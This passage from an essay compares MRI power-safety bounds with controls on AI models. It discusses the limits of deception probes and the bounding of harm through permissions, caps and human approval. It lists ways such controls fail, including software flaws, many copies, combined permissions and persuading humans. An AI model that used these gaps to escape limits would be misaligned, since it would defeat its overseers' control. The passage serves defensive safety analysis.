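when a failure of either does similar harm. With G at 1% of H and q at 0.5%, the prediction may fail in up to 1.5% of cases, and 199 clean cases are enough to show this. A team can only take this credit if it has evidence that the bound really fails that often, and someone with such evidence should first repair the bound. It is usually easier to find out where a bound fails, because its set is written down. An engineer can see that a bound covers two adults at the centre of the coil, and can add a child or another position. Nobody can read a list of the patients a network will get wrong.

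A hospital can also keep the bound and run the monitor beside it, so that the monitor can stop a scan but never allow more power. The hospital gives up the extra power that replacing the bound would allow, but the monitor can catch some patients for whom the bound is too high, and its underestimates do no extra harm.

### A bound on what a lie can do

Heating has a physical ceiling, since tissue cannot absorb more power than the coil sends out. No comparable quantity limits how often or how well a language model lies. The decision rule gives little help with deception probes either. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on eight model organisms. Even if it had caught every lie from all eight, and the eight were a random sample of deceptive models, the probe could still fail on up to 31% of such models.

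A developer can instead bound the consequences by assuming that any of the model's output may be false and working out the worst it could do with the access it has. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day, it can lose at most $100 a day, whatever its internal state. If it can read files but not delete them, a false report cannot cause the files to be lost. A separate program can rerun the tests on its code to check a report that they passed. Large payments and other irreversible steps can wait for approval from a person who has checked the facts independently.

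Limiting a model's permissions is like limiting power in the scanner. The limits hold whatever the model intends, just as an eigenvalue bound holds for every drive setting, so the developer doesn't have to know whether the model is lying. The drawback is also similar. An honest agent works under the same restrictions as a deceptive one, so people lose much of the benefit of giving it the work.

Such a bound fails if the model can do things that are not on the list. A flaw in the software may give it access that nobody meant to grant. A thousand copies of the model with a limit of $100 each can spend $100,000. Permissions that are harmless separately may be harmful together, for instance if the model can both read confidential files and send e-mail. The model can also persuade a person to do what it is not allowed to do itself, and no software setting limits that.

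Restricting a model's permissions prevents the least harm when the model only gives advice, because the harm happens when someone acts on that advice. For example, a false answer about a drug dose causes harm when someone follows it. A developer can require confirmation from an independent source before anyone acts on an answer, or keep the model from answering questions where a wrong answer could kill someone. For other questions, users depend on the model's honesty and on monitors that nobody can yet fully test.
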